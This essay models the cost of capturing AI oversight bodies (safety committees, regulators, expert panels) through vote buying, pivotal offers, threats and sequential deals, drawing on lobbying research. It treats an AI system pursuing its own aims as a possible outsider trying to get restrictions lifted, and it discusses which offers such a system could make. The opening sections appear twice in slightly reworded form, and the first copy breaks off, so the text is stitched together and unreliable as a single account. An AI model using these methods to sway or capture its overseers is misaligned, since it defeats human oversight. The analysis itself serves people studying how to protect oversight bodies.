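# What it would cost to sway an AI oversight body: lessons from the study of vote buying and lobbying

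## Who is being influenced, and what makes one member cheaper than another?

An AI oversight body is any group or official with the power to approve, stop or set conditions on what an AI developer or an AI system does. Examples include a legislature voting on an AI bill, a regulator whose director signs or refuses a licence, a safety committee or trust that a company sets up to review its own releases, and a panel of experts whose findings a government or company has agreed to follow. Some of these bodies decide by vote and some by a single signature, and any of them can settle a matter by taking no action.

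An *outsider* is anyone who tries to influence such a body without sitting on it. In AI oversight, the two main kinds are a developer that wants a model approved or a rule dropped, and an AI system with its own aim, such as getting a restriction lifted.

Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for decades as vote buying and lobbying, mostly in the US Congress. They ask which members an outsider approaches, what each one costs, and how the voting rules change the total cost. In *Bribing Voters*, Dal Bó (2004) also applies this reasoning to courts, central bank boards and zoning boards. It requires little more than members who vote and someone with a reason to pay them.

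### Seven members and a threshold

Suppose a developer asks a seven-member safety committee to approve the release of a model. Two members like the proposal and five dislike it, some much more than others. The table puts a price on that dislike: the payment, in arbitrary units, that would leave the member exactly indifferent between yes and no. (An indifferent member, by the usual convention, votes yes.)

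| Member | Vote without any offer | Payment that offsets the dislike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | yes | 0 |
| B | yes | 0 |
| C | no | 5 |
| D | no | 20 |
| E | no | 40 |
| F | no | 70 |
| G | no | 100 |

The *vote threshold* is the number of votes a proposal needs to pass. The developer already has A and B, so if the threshold is four, it must win over two more members. The cheapest are C and D, who together cost 25. This is the *capture cost*, the least an outsider must spend to be sure of the decision it wants. With a threshold of five, the developer also needs E, which raises the capture cost to 65. If the vote must be unanimous, the capture cost is 235.

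A *pivotal member* is one whose vote, given the others' votes, decides the outcome. Counting from the friendly end of the line, D supplies the deciding vote under a threshold of four and E under a threshold of five. But before any money is paid, the count is two to five, and nobody is pivotal under the four-vote rule because no single switch would carry the proposal. Once C and D have switched, the count is four to three, and A, B, C and D are all pivotal because the proposal fails if any of them defects. A and B then have as much power over the result as D does, and they cost nothing. If E also switched, the proposal would survive any single defection, so once more nobody would be pivotal.

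A *veto point* is a body or official that can stop a proposal by refusing it. Suppose G has a veto and the threshold stays at four votes. A buyer then needs G's vote and the three cheapest others, those of A, B and C, so the capture cost rises from 25 to 105. If A holds the veto instead, the cost stays at 25.

The *default outcome* is what happens if the body makes no decision. In the example, no decision means no release, so the developer has to assemble votes. If the charter let the release go ahead unless the committee objected, the developer would only have to prevent an objection.

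### The cheapest majority

*On Buying Legislatures* (Snyder 1991) gives the general version of this calculation. In its model, each member has an ideal point *z* on a line of policy positions and dislikes a policy in proportion to the square of its distance from *z*. The outsider knows every ideal point and can offer each member a different sum. The offers are *vote-contingent*, meaning the outsider pays a member for a yes vote whatever the other members do.

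Call the status quo *s* and the proposal *x*, with *x* further along the line in the outsider's direction. A member at *z* votes for the proposal once the payment *b* covers the extra dislike:

b(z) = α[(x − z)² − (s − z)²] = α[x² − s² − 2(x − s)z]

Here α measures how much the member cares about the issue. According to edegan.com's notes on *Snyder (1991)* (2016), the cheapest way to win is to pay this amount to members between the median and the indifferent member, who sits halfway between *s* and *x*. Members beyond the halfway point vote yes without being paid. Members on the far side of the median would cost the most, and the outsider doesn't need their votes.

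In a numerical example, members' ideal points are spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, so the median is 0, and *s* = 0, *x* = 0.4 and α = 1. The indifferent member is at 0.2, and the 30% of members above that point support the proposal unpaid. The outsider buys the 20% between 0 and 0.2, which is enough for a tie, and buying slightly more would win the vote. The payments fall linearly from 0.16 at the median to 0 at 0.2. The most hostile member, at −0.5, would have cost 0.56.

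Outsiders pay the members closest to indifference, and the largest of these payments goes to the least willing member the outsider still needs. In the committee above, that is D, who gets 20, while C gets 5.

A member's price depends on α as well as on opinion. α can stand for the member's own convictions or for how much constituents care, and if it doubles, so does every payment. *On Legislative Lobbying under Political Uncertainty* (Tyutin and Zaporozhets, 2017) studies members who all oppose a proposal equally but differ in how much weight they give public welfare relative to money. A member's floor price is then that weight multiplied by the welfare the proposal would destroy. The outsider looks for the group with the lowest total floor price that is large enough to pass the proposal, and pays each member of it no more than their floor price.

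All this assumes that the outsider knows what each member thinks. If the developer knows the spread of opinions on the committee but not who holds which, it has to offer everyone the same amount. An offer of 20 for each yes vote still wins under a threshold of four, but A, B, C and D all collect it, so the bill is 80 instead of 25. Under a threshold of five, the bill is 200 instead of 65. Tyutin and Zaporozhets find that when members' types are private, an outsider with a small stake spreads its offers over the whole body, while one with a large stake picks a group just large enough to win and offers its members enough to be sure of their votes.

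The baseline also leaves out rival outsiders and the *pivotal offer*, a reward that is large only if the member's vote turns out to be decisive. Dal Bó shows that such offers can bring the price down almost to nothing.

### The Tullock paradox

An outsider in this model gets a bargain because it pays only some of the members, and the payment depends on how much they dislike the decision, not on how much the decision is worth to the outsider. Real outsiders seem to get a far better bargain. In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in US politics, when campaign spending was about $200 million and public spending and regulation were worth hundreds of billions. Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1994), in *Trivial Bribes and the Corruption Ban*, note that the puzzle has come to be named after Tullock. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little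 Money in U.S. Politics?*, collected the figures below; the last column divides one by the other.

| Industry | Campaign contributions | What government provided | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defence | $13.2 million (2000) | $134 billion in procurement contracts (2000) | about 10,000 |
| Crops | $3.3 million (2000) | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports (2000) | about 6,700 |
| Dairy | $1.3 million (2000) | almost $1 billion in price supports (2002 act) | about 770 |
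| Oil and gas | $33.6 million (2000) | $1.7 billion in energy subsidies (1999) | about 50 |
| Sugar | $192,000 (1985) | more than $5 billion over five years | over 26,000 |

These ratios overstate how much the money bought, in some rows by a lot. A defence contractor has to build the aircraft, so its gain is the profit, not the full value of the contract, and it would have won some of those contracts without giving any money. *Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, has a similar problem. It compares the $70 million that the car industry spent on lobbying with the US market for new vehicles, worth nearly half a trillion dollars in 2019, rather than with the value of what the lobbying won.

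Sugar is a cleaner case, because the benefit is a transfer from consumers and the money bears on one vote in the House of Representatives. The economist Thomas Stratmann estimated that a $3,000 contribution made a member almost certain to vote yes, and that without the industry's money the subsidy would have lost by 203 to 210. It won by 267 to 146, a gain of 64 yes votes, which at $3,000 each gives the $192,000. On those numbers, an outsider that knew how every member would otherwise vote and faced no rival would have needed to switch only four votes, for $12,000.

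Researchers have proposed many explanations for the low prices, and several could be true at once:

- The outsider needs only the cheapest members, as in the baseline.
- Outsiders can make take-it-or-leave-it offers, and members who are willing to sell undercut each other.
- A later legislature can repeal the favour, so it is worth less than it looks.
- A rival may win, so each outsider discounts the prize by its chance of losing.
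- Members fail to coordinate. Rasmusen and Ramseyer argue that a member who expects to share the blame for a bad law anyway will sell for less than the blame costs.
- Pivotal offers cost the outsider little or nothing.
- Threats do the work. Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, point out that an outsider can threaten to fund a member's opponent and, if the threat succeeds, never spend the money.
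- The usual count misses most of the money.
- Contributions buy very little.

The last of these would resolve the puzzle, since something that doesn't work should have a low price. Ansolabehere and colleagues favour this view. They surveyed nearly 40 articles on contributions and votes in Congress and found that in about three out of four cases the money had no statistically significant effect or had one in the wrong direction. Even the positive results are suspect, because groups tend to give to members who already agree with them.

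They then ran their own test, using the 0-to-100 scores that the US Chamber of Commerce gave House members between 1978 and 1994 for voting its way. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate donors was associated with a change of at most 2 points, while a change in the party holding the seat was associated with more than 30. When they compared each member only with the same member in other years, the effect of money disappeared. They conclude that most political giving is a form of participation, more like a charitable gift than an investment. About 21 million Americans gave in the 2000 election, averaging $115 each.

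I would not lean on this too hard.

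## Who is being influenced, and what makes one member cheaper than another?

An AI oversight body is any group or official with the power to approve, stop or set conditions on what an AI developer or an AI system does. Examples include a legislature voting on an AI bill, a regulator whose director signs or refuses a licence, a safety committee or trust that a company sets up to review its own releases, and a panel of experts whose findings a government or company has agreed to follow. Some of these bodies decide by vote and some by one person's signature, and any of them can settle a matter by taking no action.

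An *outsider* is anyone who tries to influence such a body without sitting on it. In AI oversight, the two main kinds are a developer that wants a model approved or a rule dropped, and an AI system that pursues its own aim, such as getting a restriction lifted.

Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for decades as vote buying and lobbying, mostly in the US Congress. They ask which members an outsider approaches, what each one costs, and how voting rules change the total cost. Their reasoning requires little more than members who vote and someone with a reason to pay them, and *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) extends it to courts, central bank boards and zoning boards.

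### Seven members and a threshold

Suppose a developer asks a seven-member safety committee to approve the release of a model. Two members like the proposal and five dislike it, some much more than others. The table puts a price on that dislike: the payment, in arbitrary units, that would leave the member exactly indifferent between yes and no. (An indifferent member, by the usual convention, votes yes.)

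| Member | Vote without any offer | Payment that offsets the dislike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | yes | 0 |
| B | yes | 0 |
| C | no | 5 |
| D | no | 20 |
| E | no | 40 |
| F | no | 70 |
| G | no | 100 |

The *vote threshold* is the number of votes a proposal needs to pass. The developer already has A and B, so with a threshold of four it must win over two more members. C and D are the cheapest, at a total of 25. This total is the *capture cost*, the least an outsider must spend to be sure of the decision it wants. The capture cost rises to 65 with a threshold of five, because the developer also needs E, and to 235 if the vote must be unanimous.

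A *pivotal member* is one whose vote, given the others' votes, decides the outcome. Counting from the friendly end of the line, D supplies the deciding vote under a threshold of four and E under a threshold of five. But which members are pivotal depends on how the others vote. Before any payments, the proposal has two votes for and five against, and nobody is pivotal under the four-vote rule because no single switch would carry it. Once C and D have switched, the vote is four to three in favor, and A, B, C and D are all pivotal because the proposal fails if any of them defects. A and B then have as much power over the result as D does, although their votes cost nothing. If E also switched, nobody would be pivotal, because the proposal would pass even if one supporter defected.

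A *veto point* is a body or official that can stop a proposal by refusing it. Suppose the committee's rules give G a veto and leave the threshold at four. The cheapest four votes that include G's are those of A, B, C and G, so the capture cost rises from 25 to 105. If A holds the veto instead, the cost stays at 25.

The *default outcome* is what happens if the body makes no decision. In the example, the default is no release, so the developer has to win enough votes to approve it. If the charter instead let the release go ahead unless the committee objected, the developer would only have to prevent an objection.

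### The cheapest majority

James Snyder's *On Buying Legislatures* (1991) works out the general version of this calculation. In its model, each member has an ideal point *z* on a line of policy positions and dislikes a policy in proportion to the square of its distance from *z*. The outsider knows every ideal point and can offer each member a different sum. The offers are *vote-contingent*, meaning that the outsider pays a member for a yes vote whatever the other members do.

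Call the status quo *s* and the proposal *x*, with *x* further along the line in the outsider's direction. A member at *z* votes for the proposal once the payment *b* covers the extra dislike:

b(z) = α[(x − z)² − (s − z)²] = α[x² − s² − 2(x − s)z]

Here α measures how much the member cares about the issue. According to edegan.com's notes on *Snyder (1991)* (2016), the cheapest way to win is to pay this amount to members between the median and the indifferent member, who sits halfway between *s* and *x*. Members beyond the halfway point vote yes without being paid. Members on the far side of the median are the most expensive, and the outsider doesn't need their votes.

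For example, suppose the ideal points are spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, so that the median is 0, and let *s* = 0, *x* = 0.4 and α = 1. The member at 0.2 is indifferent, and the 30% of members above that point support the proposal unpaid. The outsider buys the 20% between 0 and 0.2, which is enough for a tie, and buying even slightly more wins the vote. The payment per member falls linearly from 0.16 at the median to zero at 0.2. The most hostile member, at −0.5, would have cost 0.56.

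An outsider pays the members closest to indifference, but the largest payment among them goes to the least willing member the outsider still needs. In the committee above, D receives 20 and C, who is more willing, receives 5.

A member's price depends only partly on opinion. Doubling α, which can represent the member's own convictions or how much constituents care, doubles every payment. In *On Legislative Lobbying under Political Uncertainty*, Tyutin and Zaporozhets (2017) study members who would all vote against a proposal but differ in how they weigh public welfare against money. The least a member will accept is the weight they give welfare relative to money, multiplied by the welfare the proposal would destroy. The outsider looks for the cheapest group of members whose votes are enough to pass the proposal, and pays none of them more than that minimum.

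The analysis so far assumes that the outsider knows what each member thinks. If the developer knows the spread of opinions on the committee but not who holds which, it has to offer everyone the same amount. An offer of 20 for each yes vote still wins under a threshold of four, but A, B, C and D all collect it, so the bill is 80 instead of 25. Under a threshold of five, the bill is 200 instead of 65. Tyutin and Zaporozhets find that when members' preferences are private, an outsider with a small stake spreads its offers over the whole body, while one with a large stake picks just enough members to win and secures their votes.

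The baseline also leaves out rival outsiders and the *pivotal offer*, a reward that is large only if the member's vote turns out to be decisive. Dal Bó shows that with such offers the price can fall to almost nothing.

### The Tullock paradox

An outsider in this model pays only some of the members, and only enough to offset their dislike of what it wants, however much the decision is worth to it. Real outsiders seem to pay far less still, relative to what is at stake. In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in US politics, when campaign spending was about $200 million and public spending and regulation were worth hundreds of billions. Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1994), in *Trivial Bribes and the Corruption Ban*, note that this puzzle is now called the Tullock paradox. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*,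 collected the figures below; the last column divides one by the other.

| Industry | Campaign contributions | What government provided | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defence | $13.2 million (2000) | $134 billion in procurement contracts (2000) | about 10,000 |
| Crops | $3.3 million (2000) | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports (2000) | about 6,700 |
| Dairy | $1.3 million (2000) | almost $1 billion in price supports (2002 act) | about 770 |
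| Oil and gas | $33.6 million (2000) | $1.7 billion in energy subsidies (1999) | about 50 |
| Sugar | $192,000 (1985) | more than $5 billion over five years | over 26,000 |

These ratios overstate how cheap influence is, in some rows by a lot. A defence contractor has to build the aircraft, so it gains only the profit, not the full value of the contract, and it would presumably have won some of those contracts without giving any money. *Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the car industry's $70 million of lobbying with a US market for new vehicles worth nearly half a trillion dollars in 2019. This comparison has the same problem, because the size of the market doesn't measure what the industry gained from lobbying.

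Sugar is a cleaner case, because the benefit is a transfer from consumers and the money relates to a single vote in the House of Representatives. The economist Thomas Stratmann estimated that a $3,000 contribution made a member almost certain to vote yes, and that without the industry's money the subsidy would have lost by 203 to 210. It won by 267 to 146. The 64 extra votes, at $3,000 each, give the $192,000. On those numbers, an outsider that knew how each member would otherwise vote and faced no rival would have needed to switch only four votes, for $12,000.

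Researchers have proposed many explanations for the low prices, and several could be true at once:

- The outsider needs only the cheapest members, as in the baseline.
- Outsiders can make take-it-or-leave-it offers, and members who are willing to sell undercut each other.
- A later legislature can repeal the favour, so it is worth less than it looks.
- A rival may win, so each outsider discounts the prize by its chance of losing.
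- Members fail to coordinate: a member who expects to share the blame for a bad law anyway, Rasmusen and Ramseyer argue, will sell for less than the blame costs.
- Pivotal offers cost the outsider little or nothing.
- Threats do some of the work, since an outsider can threaten to fund a member's opponent and then never have to spend the money, as Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, point out.
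- The usual count misses most of the money.
- Contributions buy very little.

The last of these would resolve the puzzle, since we would expect a low price for something that doesn't work. Ansolabehere and colleagues favour this view. They surveyed nearly 40 articles on contributions and votes in Congress and found that in about three out of four cases, the money had either no statistically significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. Even the positive results are suspect, because groups tend to give to members who already agree with them.

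They then ran their own test, using the scores from 0 to 100 that the US Chamber of Commerce gave House members between 1978 and 1994 for voting its way. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate donors was associated with a change of at most 2 points, while a change in the party holding the seat was associated with a change of more than 30. When they compared each member only with that member's own scores in other years, the effect of money disappeared. They conclude that most political giving is a form of participation, closer to a charitable gift than to an investment. About 21 million Americans gave in the 2000 election, $115 each on average. Ansolabehere took a milder position in Cato Unbound's *Empirical Assumptions about Rents* (2013), arguing that politics does offer gains, but that they are similar to the returns on other investments.

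This is decent evidence that contributions don't shift members of Congress in general. It is weaker evidence about targeted influence, because the Chamber's score averages 12 to 20 bills per Congress, and an outsider who swayed four members on one bill would barely affect it. Two earlier studies that also compared members with themselves reached opposite conclusions.

The result is also hard to apply to AI. Ansolabehere and colleagues think interest groups have little leverage because members of Congress answer to voters and a party, and can raise money from millions of small donors. Members of a company's safety committee have no voters, party or small donors. They may care a great deal about their professional reputations, but we can't learn from studies of Congress how well that would help them resist influence.

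In *The Political Power of Firms*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2025) tried to count the money that campaign contributions alone leave out. For 716 large US companies in 2015–16, they added up campaign contributions, lobbying, politically motivated charity, political connections and the value to politicians of employees' votes. The total averaged about $7 million per firm, or 0.05% of revenue, with a median of $2.6 million. They compare this with the median pay of an S&P 500 chief executive, $9.9 million. The sums are bigger than contributions alone suggest but still small next to what governments hand out. The largest component, the employees' votes, is an imputed value and not something the firms spent.

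### Help, threats and the cost of exposure

An outsider can sway a member with payment, but also by supplying information that changes the member's mind, threatening something the member wants to avoid, or helping the member. Hall and Deardorff, in their theory of lobbying as a "legislative subsidy", treat lobbying mainly as a grant of policy information, political intelligence and labour to legislators. An outsider without a budget, which may well describe an AI system, could still use information, threats or help.

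Influence through any channel may be discovered, and the price has to include that risk. For the member, part of the risk is the *accountability cost*, which is what he or she loses by being seen to cast a bad vote, whether or not the proposal passes. If D alone on the seven-member committee has to face angry constituents after a yes vote, at a cost of 30, D's price rises from 20 to 50, even though D's opinion of the proposal hasn't changed. The developer now does better to pay E 40 instead, and the capture cost under a threshold of four rises from 25 to 45.

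Members do not always charge enough to cover this risk. In the 1790s Georgia legislators sold 35 million acres of state land for $500,000, far below the market price, in return for bribes of about $1,000 each. Rasmusen and Ramseyer report that all but two of the legislators involved lost their seats at the next election.

The outsider also risks a penalty if the influence is exposed. Bombardini and Trebbi describe how the energy company Entergy paid $55,000, through consultants, for actors to speak in favour of a power plant at two New Orleans council meetings. When the payments became public, the city council fined Entergy $5 million, about 90 times what the actors had cost. But the campaign had helped win approval for the plant, so whether Entergy lost money overall depends on how much the plant was worth to it.

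## What does a committee cost when only one outsider is trying to influence it?

Dal Bó shows that, under some conditions, an outsider can sway a whole committee for less than it would cost to sway any one of its members deciding alone. Giving a decision to a committee can therefore make it cheaper to influence, even though the outsider has to win over several people instead of one.

The cost depends on whether members dislike voting yes or dislike what happens if the proposal passes. In the seven-member committee, D charged 20 for a yes vote whether or not the proposal passed. Suppose instead that D objects only to the model being released. A yes vote then harms D only if it changes the result, so D might sell it for very little if the proposal will pass or fail regardless.

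### The pivotal offer

In Dal Bó's model, three members vote at the same time on a proposal that needs two votes to pass. Suppose each member loses 10 if it passes, regardless of how they voted, and nothing if it fails. The outsider promises each member 0.01 for a yes vote, plus another 10 if that vote decides the outcome. The table shows one member's payoff, including both the money and any loss from the proposal.

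| How the other two vote | Member votes no | Member votes yes, no offer | Member votes yes, pivotal offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both no | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| One yes, one no | 0 | −10 | 0.01 |
| Both yes | −10 | −10 | −9.99 |

Without an offer, a member never does worse by voting no, so we expect all three to vote no. With the pivotal offer, voting yes is better than voting no by 0.01 in every row. If the other two split, the member's yes vote passes the proposal, but the extra 10 makes up for the loss. If the other two agree with each other, the member can't affect the result and gains 0.01 by voting yes. Game theorists call such a choice *dominant* because it is best whatever the others do.

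So all three vote yes. Only two votes were needed, so nobody's vote was pivotal and the outsider never owes anyone the extra 10. It has kept all its promises and spent 0.03, while the members have lost 29.97 between them. The outsider would come out ahead even if it gained only 1 from the vote.

The trick works for a committee of any size and any vote threshold short of unanimity, as long as the outsider makes the offer to at least one more member than it needs. Two officials are enough if either can approve a release alone. The outsider promises each official a large payment for being the only one to approve. Both approve, so the outsider pays neither of them.

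Suppose the figures in the table for the seven-member committee measure what each member loses if the proposal passes. A and B vote yes anyway. Pivotal offers to C, D and E bring the total to five yes votes, one more than needed, and the capture cost falls from 25 to almost nothing.

Dal Bó also points out that the proposal could pass by anything from one vote more than it needs to a unanimous vote, depending on how many members received the offer. So a lopsided vote to approve is poor evidence that the members liked the proposal.

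### Simpler offers, a single official and unanimity

A pivotal offer is complicated to explain, and Dal Bó suggests it may start more negotiation and argument than a simple one. The table compares it with the alternatives, again assuming a loss of 10 for each person who decides. The outsider has to pay slightly more than these amounts, because a member who is indifferent might still refuse.

| Who decides | Type of offer | Capture cost |
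| --- | --- | --- |
| Three members, two votes needed | Pivotal | about 0 |
| One official | Any | 10 |
| Three members, two votes needed | Vote-contingent | 20 |
| Three members, two votes needed | Outcome-contingent | 20 |
| Three members, all votes needed | Any | 30 |

With vote-contingent offers, the outsider pays two members just over 10 each for voting yes. A smaller offer might fail, because a member who expects exactly one colleague to vote yes would refuse it. An *outcome-contingent offer* is a reward that the outsider pays if the body reaches the desired decision, whoever voted for it. Two members who are each offered just over 10 on these terms want the proposal to pass, so they vote for it. If approval must be unanimous, every yes vote is pivotal, so even an outsider who makes pivotal offers has to pay all three members in full.

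So a committee of three is safer than one official against simple offers, but less safe against pivotal ones. This assumes that the official loses only as much as one committee member would. An official who felt the whole loss of 30 would cost 30 to sway, as much as the committee under unanimity.

Dal Bó's longer working paper has an example that applies directly to regulators. Suppose a government tells an official, whose job is worth 10, that approving a bad project means dismissal. An outsider who wants the project approved must then pay the official 10. Dal Bó finds that threatening to dismiss a whole committee after a bad approval, however, does nothing to prevent capture. Losing the job is one more loss that depends on the outcome, so the pivotal offer overcomes it in the same way.

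An outsider who has to pay a single official also has a reason to ask for less, since a more harmful decision costs more. Pivotal offers remove that reason, because a committee's decision costs close to nothing whether the request is mild or extreme.

### Members who expect to lose anyway

Rasmusen and Ramseyer show that an outsider can win with trivial payments even without pivotal offers. In their example, five legislators decide by majority, and the outsider offers to pay for a yes vote whether or not it is decisive. Each legislator loses 10 if the bill passes, however they voted, and loses 5 if they vote for a bill that fails. A legislator who expects the other four to vote yes will lose the 10 either way, so a tiny payment is enough to win their vote. If all five expect this, the bill passes and the outsider pays almost nothing.

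There is also an equilibrium in which everyone refuses. (In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own choice.) A legislator who expects the others to vote no would want at least 5 to join a losing side. Rasmusen and Ramseyer calculate that the outsider could break this refusal by paying three legislators 5 each, or 15 in total. An outsider with only 14 to gain wouldn't do that, so whether its bill passes depends on what the legislators expect of each other. Rasmusen and Ramseyer conclude that this outsider should spend its money on shaping those expectations.

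They compare this with an autocrat who bears the whole loss of 50. The autocrat would turn away the outsider with 14 to gain, and would charge the one with 80 to gain at least 50. The five legislators might sell for almost nothing to the outsider with 14 to gain, and Rasmusen and Ramseyer argue that they certainly would to the one with 80.

The figure of 15 looks too low. Rasmusen and Ramseyer consider a legislator whose colleagues mostly vote yes and one whose colleagues mostly vote no, but they leave out the legislator with the deciding vote. If three legislators accept 5 each and the other two vote no, each of the three has a deciding vote and would do better to give up the 5 and avoid losing 10. To be sure of three votes, the outsider has to pay just over 10 each, or about 30 in total, which matches Dal Bó's result for vote-contingent offers. An outsider with 80 to gain can afford either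 amount, so its bill passes in both cases, but it may have to spend the 30 if the legislators can see all the offers and are determined to resist.

In this model, it helps if members can talk, because once they have reassured each other that they will all refuse, nobody has a reason to accept the offer. Rasmusen and Ramseyer suggest that members could also hand their votes to a party leader, although they note that an organised group may use its discipline to charge more instead of refusing. Talking does not help against pivotal offers, because every member still gains 0.01 by breaking the agreement to refuse.

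### Members who can't predict each other

*Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) makes assumptions less favorable to the outsider. It allows only vote-contingent offers, and it assumes that if several equilibria are possible, the members end up in the one where the proposal is least likely to pass. Each member knows the size of his or her own dislike, but the outsider and the other members know only the range it falls in.

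In their main example, three members vote, the proposal needs two votes, and each member's dislike of it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The outsider publicly offers the same sum *b* to each member it approaches and wants to be certain of winning.

Suppose the outsider approaches only two members. The third votes no, so each of the two knows that if the other accepts, their own vote decides the outcome. Each member's dislike might be as high as 1, so the outsider has to offer each of them 1 to be sure of their votes, for a total of 2.

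Now suppose it approaches all three. Each member accepts if his or her dislike is below some cutoff *v*. A member is pivotal if exactly one of the other two accepts, which happens with probability 2v(1 − v). A member right at the cutoff is indifferent, so the offer must equal the dislike multiplied by the chance of being pivotal:

b = v × 2v(1 − v) = 2v²(1 − v)

The right-hand side is largest at v = 2/3, where it equals 8/27, or about 0.30. For any offer below that, some cutoff satisfies the equation, and the proposal may fail. At an offer of 0.2, for example, members with a dislike below about 0.41 accept, and the proposal passes only about 37% of the time. Above 8/27, no cutoff satisfies the equation, and in the only remaining equilibrium everyone accepts. The outsider therefore pays just over 3 × 8/27 = 8/9 in total, less than half of what it would pay without the third offer.

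An extra offer adds a payment, but it also makes every member less likely to cast the deciding vote, so all the payments get smaller. Louis-Sidois and Musolff prove that if a proposal needs *m* votes, the cheapest plan includes at least 3m/2 − 1 offers, or an offer to every member if the committee is smaller than that. A proposal that needs 20 votes would take at least 29 offers.

The factor of 1.5 comes from the case where members' dislikes are almost identical. Suppose the outsider makes *k* offers in a large committee. The members resist best if each accepts with a probability of about m/k, so that the number of acceptances is most likely to land near the threshold. A member's chance of being pivotal is then inversely proportional to the standard deviation of that number, which is √(m(1 − m/k)). Since the outsider makes *k* payments, each proportional to the chance of being pivotal, its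 total cost is proportional to

k / √(m(1 − m/k))

The outsider's total cost is lowest at k = 3m/2. If dislikes vary more, it is cheaper to approach more people, and if they are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the outsider approaches everyone. For a seven-member committee with a threshold of four, the formula gives a total cost of about 1.18 for seven small offers, compared with 4 for buying four votes outright.

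The saving depends on members being unsure about each other. Suppose all three members dislike the proposal by exactly 0.5 and know this about each other. One can then take the money while the other two refuse, each knowing that their own yes vote would pass the proposal. The outsider has to pay two of them 0.5 each, a total of 1, which is equivalent to Dal Bó's 20 in different units. When dislikes average 0.5 but members are unsure of each other's, the cost is 0.89.

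The offers also have to be public. If they are private, the price goes back up to 2, because members have no reason to believe that the outsider has approached more people than it needs when it could save money by dropping one. Pivotal offers work even in private, because a member with a dominant choice doesn't need to know what anyone else was offered. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) studies the general problem of one party making deals with many, and its results also differ between public and private offers.

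The cost also depends on whether members vote at the same time or in turn. In the three-member example, voting in turn raises it from 0.89 to 1.5. In large committees, voting in turn usually lowers the cost, because early voters accept the proposal and leave it to later voters to reject it.

### One member at a time

An outsider can also approach members one after another. Genicot and Ray (2006), in *Contracts and externalities*, study a general version of this, in which people who haven't signed a contract become worse off as others sign. They rule out failures of coordination, so nobody gives in just for fear that everyone else will, but the group still does badly. The outsider gives a few people good terms at the start and then offers the rest much less. Genicot and Ray find that the group can sometimes hold out for a while, but not forever, if the outsider can keep returning to the same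 people.

*Sequential Vote Buying* (Chen and Zápal, 2021) applies similar reasoning to votes. Each member who accepts an offer commits to voting yes, and everyone can see who has accepted. Suppose three members each lose 10 if a proposal passes, two votes are needed to pass it, and an outsider gains 25 if it passes. The outsider offers payments due only if the proposal passes.

If the first member the outsider approaches refuses, the outsider can still pay the other two 10 each and come out 5 ahead, so refusing would only delay the proposal. Chen and Zápal call this member "dispensable". A dispensable member accepts a small payment, just enough to make up for suffering the loss a little sooner. The next member is dispensable too, because the outsider needs only one more vote and has two people to choose from. If members are patient, the outsider pays almost nothing, because it could have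 afforded to pay two members 10 each.

If the outsider gains only 15, it can't afford two full payments, so the first member can stop the proposal by refusing. Promises of payment then fail, but paying up front can still work. The outsider gives the first member 10. It can't get that money back, so it would still pay up to 15 for the one other vote it needs. This makes both remaining members dispensable, so one of them accepts almost nothing. The outsider spends about 10 in total and gains 15.

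The outsider may do best to start with a member who strongly opposes the proposal. In the seven-member committee, suppose the outsider gains 30 and needs two votes besides those of A and B. In the baseline it buys C's vote for 5 and D's for 20. Without D's vote, it would have to buy C's and E's for 45, which is more than it gains, so D can hold out for the full 20. E lacks this leverage because the outsider could afford C and D instead. The outsider therefore starts with E, who dislikes the proposal twice as much as D does, then goes to C, and pays both very little. Chen and Zápal warn that a low price for votes doesn't show that there was little opposition.

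### Do these assumptions hold for a developer or an AI system?

All of these results are theoretical, and the prices near zero depend on several conditions.

**Credible promises.** A pivotal offer works only if members believe the outsider would pay the large sum if it came due. In the seven-member example, the outsider expects to pay almost nothing, but if A unexpectedly voted no, C, D and E would all be pivotal and the outsider would owe them 65. No court would enforce the promise if the payment were a bribe. Dal Bó assumes the outsider keeps its word to protect its reputation, as a large company that deals with one committee after another might. This seems plausible for a big AI developer, which has money and needs a new decision for each new model.

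The working paper also considers members who can see all the offers and ignore any that total more than the outsider stands to gain. With three members who each lose 10, a gain of just over 20 is then enough for Dal Bó's outsider to win at almost no cost. Chen and Zápal reach the same condition by a different route. I would therefore treat the price of the cheapest majority as the amount the outsider must be *able* to pay, though it may pay far less. The outsider also benefits from looking rich, unlike a buyer in an ordinary negotiation, who would rather look poor.

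An AI system acting for itself is probably in a weaker position. It may own nothing, and its developer could retrain or replace it before a payment came due, so members would have little reason to trust its promises. It might do better by offering something it can deliver immediately, such as useful work.

**Visible votes.** To make a pivotal offer, the outsider must be able to find out how each member voted. This is easy in a legislature with recorded votes. A company's internal safety committee may hide its votes from the public, but the company, which is the outsider in this case, may still be able to see them. If the outsider can observe only the final decision, it has to use outcome-contingent offers, and the cost in the three-member example rises from about 0 to 20. If it can observe the number of yes votes but not who cast them, Dal Bó finds that it can't capture a three-member committee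 for free. Larger committees are vulnerable in theory, but the scheme is complicated and every member has to know about it.

A binding agreement among members would defeat pivotal offers. If members agreed that anyone who voted yes had to pay the others 50, an offer of 10 would no longer tempt them. But they would need enough money and a way to enforce the agreement, and few expert panels have either. Dal Bó notes that repeated interaction could take the place of such an agreement. A standing committee whose members will work together for years is probably better protected than a panel that meets for a single review.

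In Dal Bó's baseline, members care only about the outcome and the money, not about how they themselves voted. If being held accountable for a yes vote would also hurt them, the outsider has to compensate them for that harm, and capture is no longer free. This probably applies to experts who sign their names to a finding.

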